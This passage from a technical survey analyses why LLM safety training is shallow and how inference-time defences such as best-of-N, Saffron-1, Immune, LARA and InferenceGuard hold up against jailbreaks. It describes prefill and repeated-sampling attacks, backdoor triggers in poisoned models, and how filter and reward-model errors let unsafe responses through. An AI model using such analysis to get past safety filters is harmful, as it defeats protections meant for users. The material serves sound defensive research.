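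Even a harmless backdoor that makes a model answer in French would give a negative ReGap at nearly every triggered prompt, if the English answer were sampled without the trigger and the French one with it. The test shows that ReGap detects a switch in behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. Fixing the responses in advance, for example by having people write them, would remove the circularity. The 40% figure is less affected, because neither response came from the prompt under test. It suggests that some irrelevant strings also weaken these models' preference for refusing.

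The poisoned models are also a special case, because their training feedback rewarded harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger. They are good evidence that a misspecified reward leads to a negative ReGap. But the claim about ordinary jailbreaks infers a misspecified reward from a negative ReGap, and poisoned models can't show that this inference is valid.

### Explanation or redescription

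An explanation of jailbreaks should identify a change to training that would prevent them. A negative ReGap means that, for a given prompt, the aligned model favours the harmful answer over the refusal more than its base model does. This is close to a restatement of the failure, though it is useful for detecting it.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned and base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma on harmful answers, and found that the two versions' next-token distributions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. The implicit reward of a harmful answer therefore depends mostly on its first few tokens.

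The opening of a response strongly affects whether the rest is harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made the base model start with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, with no safety training. Starting an aligned model's response with a few tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate from near zero to over 50%.

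This may explain why repeated sampling works. If safety training mainly makes the model more likely to open with a refusal, an occasional sample will still open without one, and the model may then continue much as its base model would. In the two-response example, training could produce the whole ReGap of 6 by cutting the chance of a compliant opening from 80% to 0.98% and changing nothing after it.

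Qi and colleagues also suggest why training affects only the opening of a response. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model itself produces, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful continuation to penalise. The weakness would therefore remain even if the reward model could score every possible response correctly. This is the main disagreement with the misspecification account. On that account, the scores are wrong and a better reward model would help, but it would do little if training seldom reached the responses that need scoring.

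*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the same pattern to the training gradients. After an opening such as "I cannot", even a base model usually continues with a refusal. When a model learns by imitating examples, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 minus that token's current probability. A refusal word with a probability of 20% at the start gets a push of 0.8, while a later word that already has a probability of 99% gets 0.01. Training therefore changes the probabilities of the early tokens much more than those of the later ones.

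This account suggests an intervention, which a negative ReGap does not, and Qi and colleagues tried it. They trained a model on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. After this training, the model differed more from its base model at later tokens and was often more robust to attacks, including repeated sampling. They don't claim that the training stopped every attack, but this result is better causal evidence than a correlation between ReGap and attack success.

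Some of Xie and colleagues' results also fit the shallow account. On most of their target models, the attacks lowered ReGap to around zero, with nearly half of the prompts below zero. At zero, the aligned model favours refusing no more than its base does, which is roughly what we would expect if the attacks cancelled the safety training. If the reward had truly favoured harmful answers, most values should have been clearly negative.

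Many current models are shallowly aligned, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as the usual case, but it isn't inevitable. In that paper's method, the model writes a short assessment before deciding whether to answer, and safety training changes the model's output throughout the assessment instead of only in the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a reasoning model that stays far from its base model throughout its responses to safety prompts but close to it on general prompts. For such models, the implicit reward would reflect more than the opening of a response, although a large divergence alone doesn't prove that the later tokens are safer.

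### The safety-net theorem

Beetham and colleagues approach the problem from the attacker's side, by measuring how much harm safety training still prevents when someone optimises against it. Write R_s for the safe reward and R_u for the unsafe one. Their theorem states that

safety net ≤ max(R_u − R_s) − min(R_u − R_s),

where the maximum and minimum are over all responses to the prompt. The proof starts from the fact that π_algo makes the best possible trade between unsafe reward and divergence from the aligned model. The fully unsafe policy can therefore beat it by at most β times the KL divergence of π_unsafe from the aligned model. The formula for the tilted distribution turns that divergence into averages of R_u − R_s, and replacing the averages with the extreme values gives the theorem.

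Beetham and colleagues suggest that the unsafe reward could be as simple as −R_s, as in the two-response example. The difference R_u − R_s is then −2R_s, and the bound is twice the range of the safe reward. In the example that is 12, while the actual safety net is 1.20. A tighter bound of 6 follows without the theorem, because two averages of the same reward can't differ by more than its range. The KL divergence in the middle of the proof gives 4.6, so most of the looseness comes from the last step. In general, the theorem can improve on the range bound only if the safe and unsafe rewards partly agree, but the interesting case for measuring safety is when they conflict.

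The reversed reward also makes the safety net hard to interpret. Training on the reversed reward multiplies each response's probability by exp(−R_s/β), which exactly cancels the factor from safety training, so the best policy an attacker can reach is the base model. The safety net then measures how much more harmful the base model could become, not how well the safety training resists attack.

The safety net is more informative when the two rewards can differ in strength. Suppose the developer doubles the safe rewards to 6 for the refusal and −6 for the harmful answer, while the attacker's rewards stay at −3 and 3. The attacker's resulting policy refuses 99% of the time, and the safety net rises from 1.20 to 5.94, close to its maximum of 6. In this case a large value indicates resistance, at least to an attacker who is subject to the same KL penalty.

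A real attacker may not be limited in that way. With the original rewards, an attacker who sends the prompt about 163 times has an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, the same chance as a single attempt on the base model. With the doubled rewards, reaching that chance takes about 65,000 attempts, which may still be feasible for an automated attack.

### Does a larger safety net mean a safer model?

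Beetham and colleagues treat a higher upper bound as better for the defender, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. A small bound would guarantee a small safety net, but the safety net could still be zero when the bound is large, so only a lower bound could show that a model resists jailbreaks.

The bound might still predict resistance in practice, and Beetham and colleagues report that higher safety-net scores go with lower attack success. They cite Llama-2-7B, which has the highest score (253.5) and the lowest success rate, and Falcon-7B, which has the lowest score (211.1) and one of the highest success rates. Pythia is an exception, because its score of 247.5 is the third highest of the six models, above Vicuna-7B's 245.6, yet their attack succeeded on the first attempt 76% of the time, more often than on any other model and six times as often as on Vicuna-7B.

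The other five models fall in the claimed order. With Pythia included, the rank correlation between score and first-attempt success is −0.66. Six models in random order would have a correlation at least that negative about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence for the claim, and one more exception like Pythia could remove most of it.

The scores don't measure the quantity in the theorem either. Beetham and colleagues had no pair of safe and unsafe reward models to compare. For each request they sampled ten altered prompts, measured the perplexity of an affirmative opening under the target model (higher when the text is less probable) and subtracted the lowest value from the highest. This measures the spread across prompts, whereas the theorem concerns the range across responses to one prompt. A model could have a large spread because a few altered prompts make compliance very unlikely, even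 if others make it easy. The scores also vary somewhat from run to run, so it is hard to conclude much from the 4 points that separate Vicuna-7B, Pythia and Vicuna-13B.

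## Best-of-N as a defence: returning the safest response

A reward gap shows how safety training has changed a model. An operator who doubts that the training was enough can also use best-of-N to generate several responses, check them, and return only the safest to the user.

### From candidates to a returned response

Let M be the number of candidate responses the operator draws for each prompt, and let N be the number of attempts an attacker makes. The user gets the candidate with the highest safety score if that score clears a threshold, and a standard refusal otherwise.

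Without a threshold, the operator returns an unsafe response with probability u^M even if the scorer is perfect, where u is the chance that a single response is unsafe. Adding a threshold lets a perfect scorer block every unsafe response, even at M = 1, so extra candidates only make refusals rarer. If 20% of a model's responses to some question are unsafe, the operator refuses 20% of the time with one candidate and 0.16% of the time with four.

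Ranking by safety alone can increase refusals of harmless questions, because a flat refusal is usually about the safest thing a model can write. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question 10% of the time, and the scorer rates refusals above everything else. Best-of-16 then refuses 81% of the time, since it returns a refusal if any of the 16 candidates is one. To avoid this, operators can rank the acceptably safe responses by helpfulness, or subtract a safety penalty from a helpfulness score.

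### Scoring an unfinished response

Best-of-N waits until each response is complete, but a scorer can also intervene earlier. In controlled decoding, it adjusts the probability of every candidate token z, given the text s so far:

new probability of z ∝ π(z|s)·exp(Q(s, z)/α).

Here π is the model and Q(s, z) is the average safety score of the finished response if the model continues from z. This is the tilted distribution again, applied to one token at a time. Suppose a compliant word has a probability of 90% and a Q of 0, while a refusing word has a probability of 10% and a Q of 3. The refusing word's probability rises to 69% with α = 1 and to 98% with α = 0.5.

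Beam search keeps several partial responses, extends each one in several ways and keeps the extensions with the highest scores. Monte Carlo tree search treats the response as a series of decisions and simulates what might follow a choice before making it.

All these methods can abandon an unsafe response early, which could save a lot of computation. Suppose a response has five sentences, and each has a 50% chance of being safe if the earlier ones were. A complete response is safe 1 time in 32, so finding a safe one takes 32 responses on average, or 160 sentences. A search that checks each sentence and redraws the unsafe ones needs to generate only about 10 sentences.

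That saving depends on a scorer that can judge an unfinished response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared several token-by-token methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model for complete responses worked poorly when applied to partial ones, as did a scorer trained on partial responses that were each given the complete response's label. A scorer trained to predict the finished response's score did better. But best-of-N gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than any of the token-by-token methods.

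### Saffron-1 and the cost of frequent scoring

Scoring partial responses also takes computation. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this computation matters when a model is under attack. They defended Llama 3 8B with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, as the scorer. The attack fixes the first 10 tokens of the model's reply so that it already sounds compliant when the model starts writing. This exploits the weakness Qi and colleagues described, that safety training mainly affects how a response opens. The model then wrote at most 32 more tokens, and the scorer ignored the 10 fixed tokens.

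With a budget of about 90 TFLOP (a TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search. Beam search and tree search had done well on reasoning problems, but they defended against the attack less well than best-of-N, the simplest of the three methods.

The number of calls to the scorer explains most of this. Best-of-8 makes 8 calls, one for each finished response. A beam search that keeps 8 partial responses and considers 10 next tokens for each makes 80 calls per token, or 2,560 over 32 tokens. Llama Guard has an eighth as many parameters as the model it protects, but that many calls can still take more compute than generating the text. Qiu and colleagues add that reasoning methods often compare final answers and take a majority vote, which doesn't work for open-ended responses.

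They also varied how widely each method searched. Increasing the number of extensions beam search considered for each partial response from two to four reduced attack success from 78% to 56%, but raised computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Looking two steps ahead in tree search reduced attack success from 91% to 88%. These rates all match multiples of 1/32, so they probably come from 32 prompts, and the reduction from looking ahead would then be a single prompt.

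Qiu and colleagues conclude that more exploration makes search less efficient. They define efficiency as log(L/C)/A, where C is the computation used, A is the attack success rate and L is an upper limit on computation, which they set at 500 TFLOP for beam search. The narrower beam search scores 1.80 and the wider one 0.80. However, the wider search would score higher with any L above about 3,800 TFLOP. The comparison at equal budgets is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of L.

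Their own method, Saffron-1, uses a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single call, which would reduce the 80 calls per token in the example to 8. To train it, they had Llama Guard score partial texts from a public set of conversations, producing about 4 million scores, and then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict those scores. Each training example gives a score only for the token that came next. The scorer's ratings are therefore unreliable for tokens that never appear in the data, so the search excludes them. Saffron-1 also reuses the computation for any opening that several partial responses share.

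The main comparison used two sets of harmful requests and gave every method about as much computation as best-of-32.

| Attack success rate | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-32 | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to bring attack success down to roughly 40%, while the strongest alternative needed about 190 TFLOP. A search that kept 64 partial responses reduced attack success to 33.6% on HEx-PHI. This is a clear improvement over best-of-N, but the attack still worked on about a third of requests.

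Best-of-32 also did much worse than the simple formula predicts. If every response had an 89.7% chance of being harmful, all 32 would be harmful only 3% of the time, yet the attack succeeded on 58% of the HEx-PHI requests. Some requests probably produced harmful text almost every time. Llama Guard may also have chosen harmful responses when safe ones were available.

These causes are hard to tell apart because Qiu and colleagues don't name the judge that counted successful attacks. If the judge was the same Llama Guard model, the scorer made no mistakes by the judge's standard, so all 32 candidates must have been harmful whenever best-of-32 failed. A refusal threshold would have stopped all of those attacks. If the judge was a different model, scorer errors could explain part of the 58%.

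Saffron-1 also did not measure helpfulness on ordinary requests. It compared some of its responses with those of a model trained by Qi and colleagues' method, which began 77% of its responses with the same refusal phrase. Saffron-1's responses were more varied and sometimes directed the user to support, but all of them were to harmful requests. The 32-token limit is also a weakness because a response that looks safe after a sentence or two may still turn harmful.

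### Defending after the attacker has moved

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue in *IMMUNE* that defending a model at the time of use has an advantage over safety training. A developer trains a model without knowing which jailbreaks people will invent, and attackers then look for prompts that the training didn't cover. An operator who intervenes during generation already has the attacker's prompt and only needs to find a safe response to it.

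Game theory expresses this as an inequality. Let V(q, π) be the safety of policy π on prompt q, which the defender wants to be high and the attacker low. Then

max_π min_q V(q, π) ≤ min_q max_π V(q, π).

The defender commits to a policy first in the left-hand expression and responds to the attacker's choice in the right-hand one. (Ghosal and colleagues label the two expressions the other way round, but their verbal argument matches this version.) Suppose there are two kinds of jailbreak and two safeguards, each of which stops a different kind. A defender who has to commit to one safeguard loses to an attacker who uses the jailbreak it doesn't stop, while a defender who sees the prompt first can choose the safeguard that works.

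The argument overstates the difference, because a trained model also sees the prompt before it responds. If training could set the response to every prompt separately, one policy could be best on all prompts at once, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. Training falls short of this because one set of weights has to handle every prompt after learning from a limited number of examples. Best-of-N does have the advantage that an operator can use extra computation on the prompt that arrived. But the operator still has to choose the scorer in advance, and an attacker can look for prompts that mislead it.

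Their method, Immune, is a form of controlled decoding. At each step it takes 10 candidate tokens from the model, adjusts their probabilities with an 8-billion-parameter safety reward model and draws one. Ghosal and colleagues prove a bound on how much safety reward Immune loses under attack, compared with an ideal policy on ordinary prompts:

loss ≤ R_max·√KL(p₀ ‖ p_adv) + α·KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_safe).

R_max is the highest possible reward, p₀ and p_adv are the distributions of ordinary and attack prompts, ρ* is the ideal policy and ρ_safe is the trained model. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the loss can't exceed R_max anyway, so the bound is useful only when the first KL divergence is below 1 nat. Suppose an ordinary user always sends the plain request. If an attacker sends it less than 37% of the time, the divergence exceeds 1 nat, and if the attacker never sends it, the divergence is infinite.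 The theorem therefore gives little assurance against a determined attacker.

The experiments are more informative. Ghosal and colleagues tested five models that take images as well as text. For the text-based jailbreaks in the table, they drew three responses per prompt and counted the attack as successful if a judge flagged any of the three.

| Model | No defence | Best other defence | Immune |
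|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 60.27% | 19.23% | 2.45% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.39% | 12.86% | 2.10% |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 67.15% | 27.74% | 18.34% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 70.62% | 33.21% | 32.94% |
| Qwen-VL | 22.99% | 14.42% | 8.58% |

The judge was a different model from the scorer, so these figures are not just the score that Immune was optimising. Immune also worked against attacks through images, cutting the success rate of unrestricted adversarial noise on LLaVA-1.6 from 65% to 16%.

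The protection varied considerably between models, however, and on MiniGPT-4 13B Immune was barely better than its best competitor. On MiniGPT-4 7B, it let through 45% of attacks that combined a logic-based prompt with an image of random noise, compared with 23% for another defence. Ghosal and colleagues also used fixed collections of attacks and acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who know about the defence. Their results therefore don't show how much of Immune's advantage would remain if attackers could adapt to it.

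### Limits on average cost and on every response

An operator who subtracts a safety penalty from a helpfulness score has to decide how large the penalty should be. Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), calculates it from a limit on average harm. Let r be a learned helpfulness reward and c a learned cost that is higher for more harmful responses. The aim is to maximise average r, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping average c at or below a limit τ. The solution ranks responses by

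r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y),

where λ is the price of harm. For each λ, the tilted distribution has some average cost, and

d(average cost)/dλ = −(average variance of the cost)/β ≤ 0.

Because raising λ never raises the average cost, a binary search can find the λ at which the cost meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues ran this search on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a limit of −4 required λ ≈ 0.6, and best-of-20 then had an average cost of −4.13. A limit of −4.5 required λ ≈ 17, and no λ could meet a limit of −5, because best-of-N can only choose among responses that the model produces.

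The guarantee assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, and that the calibration prompts resemble the prompts the model receives in use. The calculation is exact for the tilted distribution. Best-of-N only approximates that distribution, but in tests by Chittepu and colleagues, best-of-20 met every feasible limit. They present the same λ only as a heuristic for token-by-token methods.

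The average cost can also be low when a few responses are very harmful. If 99 responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −4.45, which is below a limit of −4. The average covers prompts as well as responses, so low costs on ordinary prompts can offset high costs on jailbreaks, but an attacker sends only the prompts on which the defence does badly.

In tests on 1,024 prompts scored by learned reward and cost models, best-of-N with LARA's λ had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of any method that leaves the model unchanged. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, its scores for both qualities hardly changed between λ = 0, the calibrated value and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues explain this by noting that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two qualities were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the learned models), so it may have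 been rating overall quality. That is plausible, but if the penalty had removed many seriously harmful responses, even crude ratings should have shown some improvement.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a stricter limit. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a budget for its total safety cost, tracks how much remains as the model writes, and requires the response to stay within the budget with probability 1. In the theory, a response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty. Any positive chance of exceeding the budget therefore makes a policy's average penalty infinite, so a policy with a finite average penalty exceeds the budget with probability zero.

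The proof requires non-negative costs, so that later text can't restore a spent budget. It also assumes that an optimal policy with a finite average penalty exists, so the model must be able to stay within budget on every prompt. The guarantee applies to that optimal policy, but InferenceGuard only approximates it, with a limited search and a finite penalty. A small network uses the model's internal state to predict whether the budget will last and how good the finished response will be. The search keeps the most promising continuations, and if none looks safe, it samples new ones that avoid the tokens from the failed attempts.

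InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% on the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The Alpaca-7B result shows how far a practical search can fall short of a guarantee with probability 1. The test set has 3,400 prompts, and even a perfect score on all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,100.

Ji and colleagues found that InferenceGuard was safer than best-of-N and beam search with the same budget rule. Search did poorly in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, but InferenceGuard's scorer is a small network that reuses the model's own internal state, which may explain the difference. Saffron-1 also improved on best-of-N by reducing the compute needed to score partial responses. These results suggest that searching during generation is worthwhile when the scorer uses little compute and has learned to judge partial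 responses.

Neither LARA nor InferenceGuard guarantees safety itself, because both limit a learned cost that may be wrong. Ji and colleagues measured their safety rates with the same cost model that defined the budget. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) also used one model to guide and evaluate a defence, which adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt instead of choosing among responses. OpenAI's moderation service guided the adjustments and judged the results, and almost no responses were still flagged afterwards. Neither LARA nor InferenceGuard has been evaluated in a test designed around jailbreaks, which Ji and colleagues leave to future work.

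### The contest between candidates and attempts

If an attacker's prompt produces a harmful response with probability p, and the operator has a perfect scorer but no refusal threshold, each attempt succeeds with probability p^M, so

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p^M)^N.

The table uses p = 0.5. In the last column, the scorer also has a 1% chance per attempt of choosing a harmful response when a safe one is available.

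| Candidates per attempt, M | Perfect scorer, N = 100 | Perfect scorer, N = 10,000 | 1% scorer error, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.8% | over 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 9.3% | over 99.9% | 66.8% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.95% | 63.4% |

With a perfect scorer, the defender has the better side of the contest. Each extra candidate multiplies the number of attempts that the attacker needs by about 1/p, which is 2 here. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below δ, the operator needs roughly

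M ≥ log(N/δ) / log(1/p).

For δ = 1%, the operator needs 20 candidates against 10,000 attempts and 27 against a million. The number needed rises quickly when the prompt is more effective. With p = 0.9, it is 132 against 10,000 attempts.

Scorer errors remove most of this advantage. If the scorer errs on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least 63% of the time, however large M is. Once M reaches 7 in this example, a scorer error is more likely than a set of candidates that are all harmful. The error rate might also rise with M, since each extra candidate is another chance for an unsafe response to pass a filter and rank first.

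Some prompts make every candidate response harmful, so selecting the safest one fails even if the scorer makes no mistakes. If 1 in 1,000 of an attacker's prompts does this, an attacker who tries 1,000 different prompts succeeds at least 63% of the time, whatever the number of candidates M. A refusal threshold can stop these attacks if the scorer recognises the responses as harmful. The attacker then succeeds only when the scorer makes a mistake, so improving the scorer does more for safety than drawing more candidates.

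Success rates measured over a few attempts reveal little about persistent attackers. Immune's 2.45% on LLaVA-1.6 is the success rate after three responses. If the same few prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the rate will still be 2.45% after 100 responses. If every prompt has the same small chance of success, it will be 56%. The true figure for an attacker who resends the same prompts should lie between these values. Operators can also reduce the attacker's N by limiting the number of attempts or screening incoming prompts.

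### Cost, delay and needless refusals

An operator who always draws M candidates spends the extra compute on every request, including harmless ones, while an attacker spends it only on attacks. The operator can instead draw one response at a time and stop at the first that meets a safety threshold. If 99% of responses to ordinary prompts pass, this takes an average of 1.01 candidates per ordinary prompt, so most of the extra work falls on suspicious requests. However, the operator can no longer choose the most helpful of several acceptable responses.

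Unlike best-of-N, fine-tuning takes extra compute only once, during training, and not for each response. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, a model fine-tuned under a safety constraint had a better trade-off than best-of-N. Best-of-N also can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the selection step.

Best-of-N adds delay even if the operator draws all the candidates in parallel. The system has to wait for the slowest candidate and then score them all before it can show the user any text. Token-by-token methods can in principle show text as they generate it, but each token takes longer. Ghosal and colleagues found that Immune, one such method, increased the average response time from 3.5 to 4.9 seconds on LLaVA-1.6 and from 1.9 to 4.6 seconds on Qwen-VL.

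Immune had little effect on general ability. Its average score on a test of image understanding was 33.75, against 34.07 with no defence, while a rival defence that adds safety instructions to the prompt scored 27.25. This is good evidence that Immune leaves most ordinary answers intact, but the test contains few questions that a safety scorer might misclassify as harmful.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested their defence on 210 harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. They report that it didn't raise the moderation scores of the responses, and take this as evidence that it doesn't push the model towards refusing. But needless refusals would also get low moderation scores, so this measure can't detect them.

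Drawing more candidates can reduce needless refusals if the scorer's mistakes are independent. A scorer that wrongly rejects 10% of safe responses would then reject all four safe candidates only 0.01% of the time. But the scorer may reject every accurate answer to a question about medication doses because of the subject itself, and the operator would then refuse no matter how many candidates the model wrote.

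## When an imperfect filter meets reward ranking

A scorer that errs on 1% of attempts already removes most of the defender's advantage from drawing extra candidates. In constrained best-of-N, the error rate can also rise with the number of candidates. The safety filter wrongly accepts a few unsafe responses, the reward model scores some of them highly, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one that outscores every safe alternative. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), Akifumi Wachi, Takumi Tanabe and Youhei Akimoto work out when this happens and measure it on a language model. It can happen without an attacker resending or rewording a prompt, because the operator already draws many candidates for each one.

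### Contamination and amplification

Let N now be the number of responses the operator draws for one prompt. The filter gives each response a safety score between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score is at least b. Constrained best-of-N returns the accepted response with the highest reward score, or declines to answer if the filter rejects all N.

An imperfect filter accepts some unsafe responses along with safe ones. Safety hacking occurs when the operator returns one of these unsafe responses, whether or not anyone intended it. Declining to answer never counts as safety hacking.

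Contamination is the presence of unsafe responses among the accepted ones, and κ is their share. If the filter accepts 400 of 1,000 responses and 10 of the 400 are unsafe, κ is 2.5%. An operator who picked an accepted response at random would return an unsafe one 2.5% of the time, however many candidates there were. Amplification is how much ranking by reward raises that rate above κ.

Reward hacking, as Khalaf and colleagues define it, comes from errors in the reward model. Safety hacking requires only an error by the filter, because even a random choice among the responses it accepts will sometimes return an unsafe one. The reward model amplifies safety hacking when it also tends to rank these unsafe responses above the safe ones.

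### The chance of returning an unsafe response

Choose any reward score t. Let S be the probability that a single response is safe, accepted and scores above t, and let U be the probability that it is unsafe, accepted and scores above t. With probability (1 − S)^N, none of the N candidates is a safe accepted response above t. With probability (1 − S − U)^N, there is no accepted response above t of either kind. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the cases where at least one unsafe accepted candidate scores above t and no safe one does. The operator then always returns an unsafe response, so

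P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − S)^N − (1 − S − U)^N.

The bound holds for every t, so one can use whichever t makes it largest. An upper bound follows in the same way, from the cases where a safe accepted candidate scores above t and no unsafe one does.

In the simplest case, some unsafe responses outscore every safe one. If t is the highest score that any safe accepted response can get, then S = 0. With U = 0.01, the bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

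Usually a few safe responses score above t as well. With S = 0.001 and U = 0.01, the bound is 57% at N = 100 and 60% at N = 500, but below 1% at N = 5,000, because by then a safe candidate has almost certainly scored above t too. Whether the operator still returns an unsafe response depends on what happens at even higher scores. The limit theorem therefore uses a threshold t_N that can change with N. If there are thresholds for which

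N·S(t_N) → 0 and N·U(t_N) → ∞,

then the probability of safety hacking tends to 1. The two products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe accepted candidates above the threshold.

Wachi and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the reward model's errors have roughly normal upper tails, with a larger standard deviation for unsafe accepted responses than for safe ones. As N grows, the probability of selecting an unsafe response then approaches 1, however rare such responses are. This happens even if safe responses are truly better by any fixed amount, although it then takes a larger N.

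If response length is capped, the number of possible responses is finite, so a large enough sample will include the highest-scoring response that the filter accepts. Without ties, the probability of safety hacking tends to 1 as N grows if that response is unsafe, and to 0 if it is safe. Reaching this limit could take an astronomical number of samples, so the bound for finite N is more useful in practice. For example, if an operator expects at most 0.1 safe accepted candidates above some score and at least 3 unsafe ones, the probability of safety hacking is at least 0.9·(1 − e^−3), or about 86%.

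### Why a small average error gives little protection

Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two responses. The model gives the safe one 99.9% of the time and the unsafe one 0.1%. The filter scores the safe response correctly and gives the unsafe one a score of exactly b, so it accepts both. The two responses are equally good by the true reward, but the reward model overrates the unsafe one by a small amount ξ. Best-of-N therefore returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the candidates, as with the 1 worthless response in 1,000 earlier. The chance that it appears reaches 95% at about N = 3,000.

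Both models are very accurate by the usual measures. With b = 0.95, the filter's root-mean-square error is about 0.03 and the reward model's is about 0.03·ξ. The overrating ξ can be arbitrarily small, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If unsafe responses were ten times rarer, the filter's measured error would be even lower, and the operator would reach 95% at about N = 30,000.

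The averages mislead because they describe responses drawn from the reference policy, while selection can concentrate on a response that the policy rarely gives. The example is deliberately unfavourable, though. If the reward model had underrated the unsafe response by ξ instead, its average error would be the same, but the operator would return the unsafe response only if all N candidates were unsafe. Average error is therefore a poor predictor of how often safety hacking will happen.

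### A simulation with known answers

A simulation shows the effect at intermediate values of N. Each response belongs to one of three classes, and its learned reward is its true reward plus a normally distributed error.

| | Safe and accepted | Unsafe and accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 39% | 1% | 60% |
| True reward | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the reward error | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

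As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the safety hacking rate among answered prompts rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200, the value for the unsafe class. Picking an accepted response at random kept the safety hacking rate near its starting level.

A rough calculation explains the result. At N = 8,192 there are about 3,200 safe accepted candidates, and the best of them typically scores 1.5. Only 82 accepted candidates are unsafe, but about a tenth of them score above 1.5, so around eight outrank every safe one. At N = 100 there is one unsafe accepted candidate on average, and the top-ranked response has only about a 14% chance of being unsafe.

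Safety hacking in the simulation depends on the wider errors on unsafe responses. When Wachi and colleagues gave the errors a standard deviation of 0.2 for both safe and unsafe accepted responses, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32. With 0.6 for the unsafe responses, the rate at N = 8,192 was 69.7%. They chose these values themselves, so the simulation can't show whether real reward models make larger errors on unsafe responses.

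### Two reward models on the same responses

Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from three public safety collections, AdvBench, HarmBench and *JailbreakBench* (2024). They drew 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The filter, Llama Guard 3 8B, accepted a response if it assigned at least a 95% probability that the response was safe. To determine which responses were actually unsafe, they treated the labels from a classifier released with HarmBench as correct.

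They ranked the accepted responses with one reward model, Beaver, and then again with another, Skywork. The responses, filter decisions and safety labels stayed the same. The table gives the rate of safety hacking among prompts that got an answer, and breaks down the rate at N = 256 by cause (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
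| Rate at N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe candidate among those accepted | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Drawing more candidates made the system less safe when Beaver ranked them and safer when Skywork did. Only the ranking differed, so it accounts for the whole gap of 6.6 percentage points at N = 256. A perfect ranking would have reduced the rate of unsafe responses to 1.6%, so Skywork also chose an unsafe response on many prompts where a safe one was available.

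The division by cause is weaker evidence on its own. With one candidate there is nothing to outrank, so all of the 9.1% falls under "no safe candidate". As N grows, most prompts get at least one safe accepted response, so cases would move to the other row even if the operator chose at random. The comparison between the two reward models doesn't have this problem, because the same shift affects both.

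Amplification with Beaver was also modest. Drawing 256 times as many responses raised the rate by a factor of about 1.5, far short of the near-certainty in the simulation. GPT-5-mini's ratings, which were meant to be higher for safe and useful responses, fell as N grew, while Beaver's scores rose. However, useless and unsafe responses both scored zero on GPT-5-mini's scale, so part of that fall may have nothing to do with safety.

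The researchers repeated the Beaver test with a different filter, ShieldGemma 2B, and set its threshold to accept about the same share of responses. The rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points respectively, so this is only weak evidence of amplification.

The ShieldGemma results also show how much the rate of unsafe answers depends on the ranking. At N = 256, when the filter had accepted both safe and unsafe candidates, an unsafe one ranked first 35% of the time. Combined with the overall unsafe rate, this implies that about 40% of the answered prompts had at least one unsafe accepted response. With the same filter and candidates, the unsafe rate could have ranged from 1% with the best possible ranking to 40% with the worst.

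These rates leave out prompts that the system declined to answer. With ShieldGemma, the share of declined prompts fell from 14.2% at N = 1 to 1.3% at N = 256, because the filter rarely rejects all 256 responses. Across all prompts, the chance of an unsafe output rose from roughly 10% to 15%.

### What the reward models had learned

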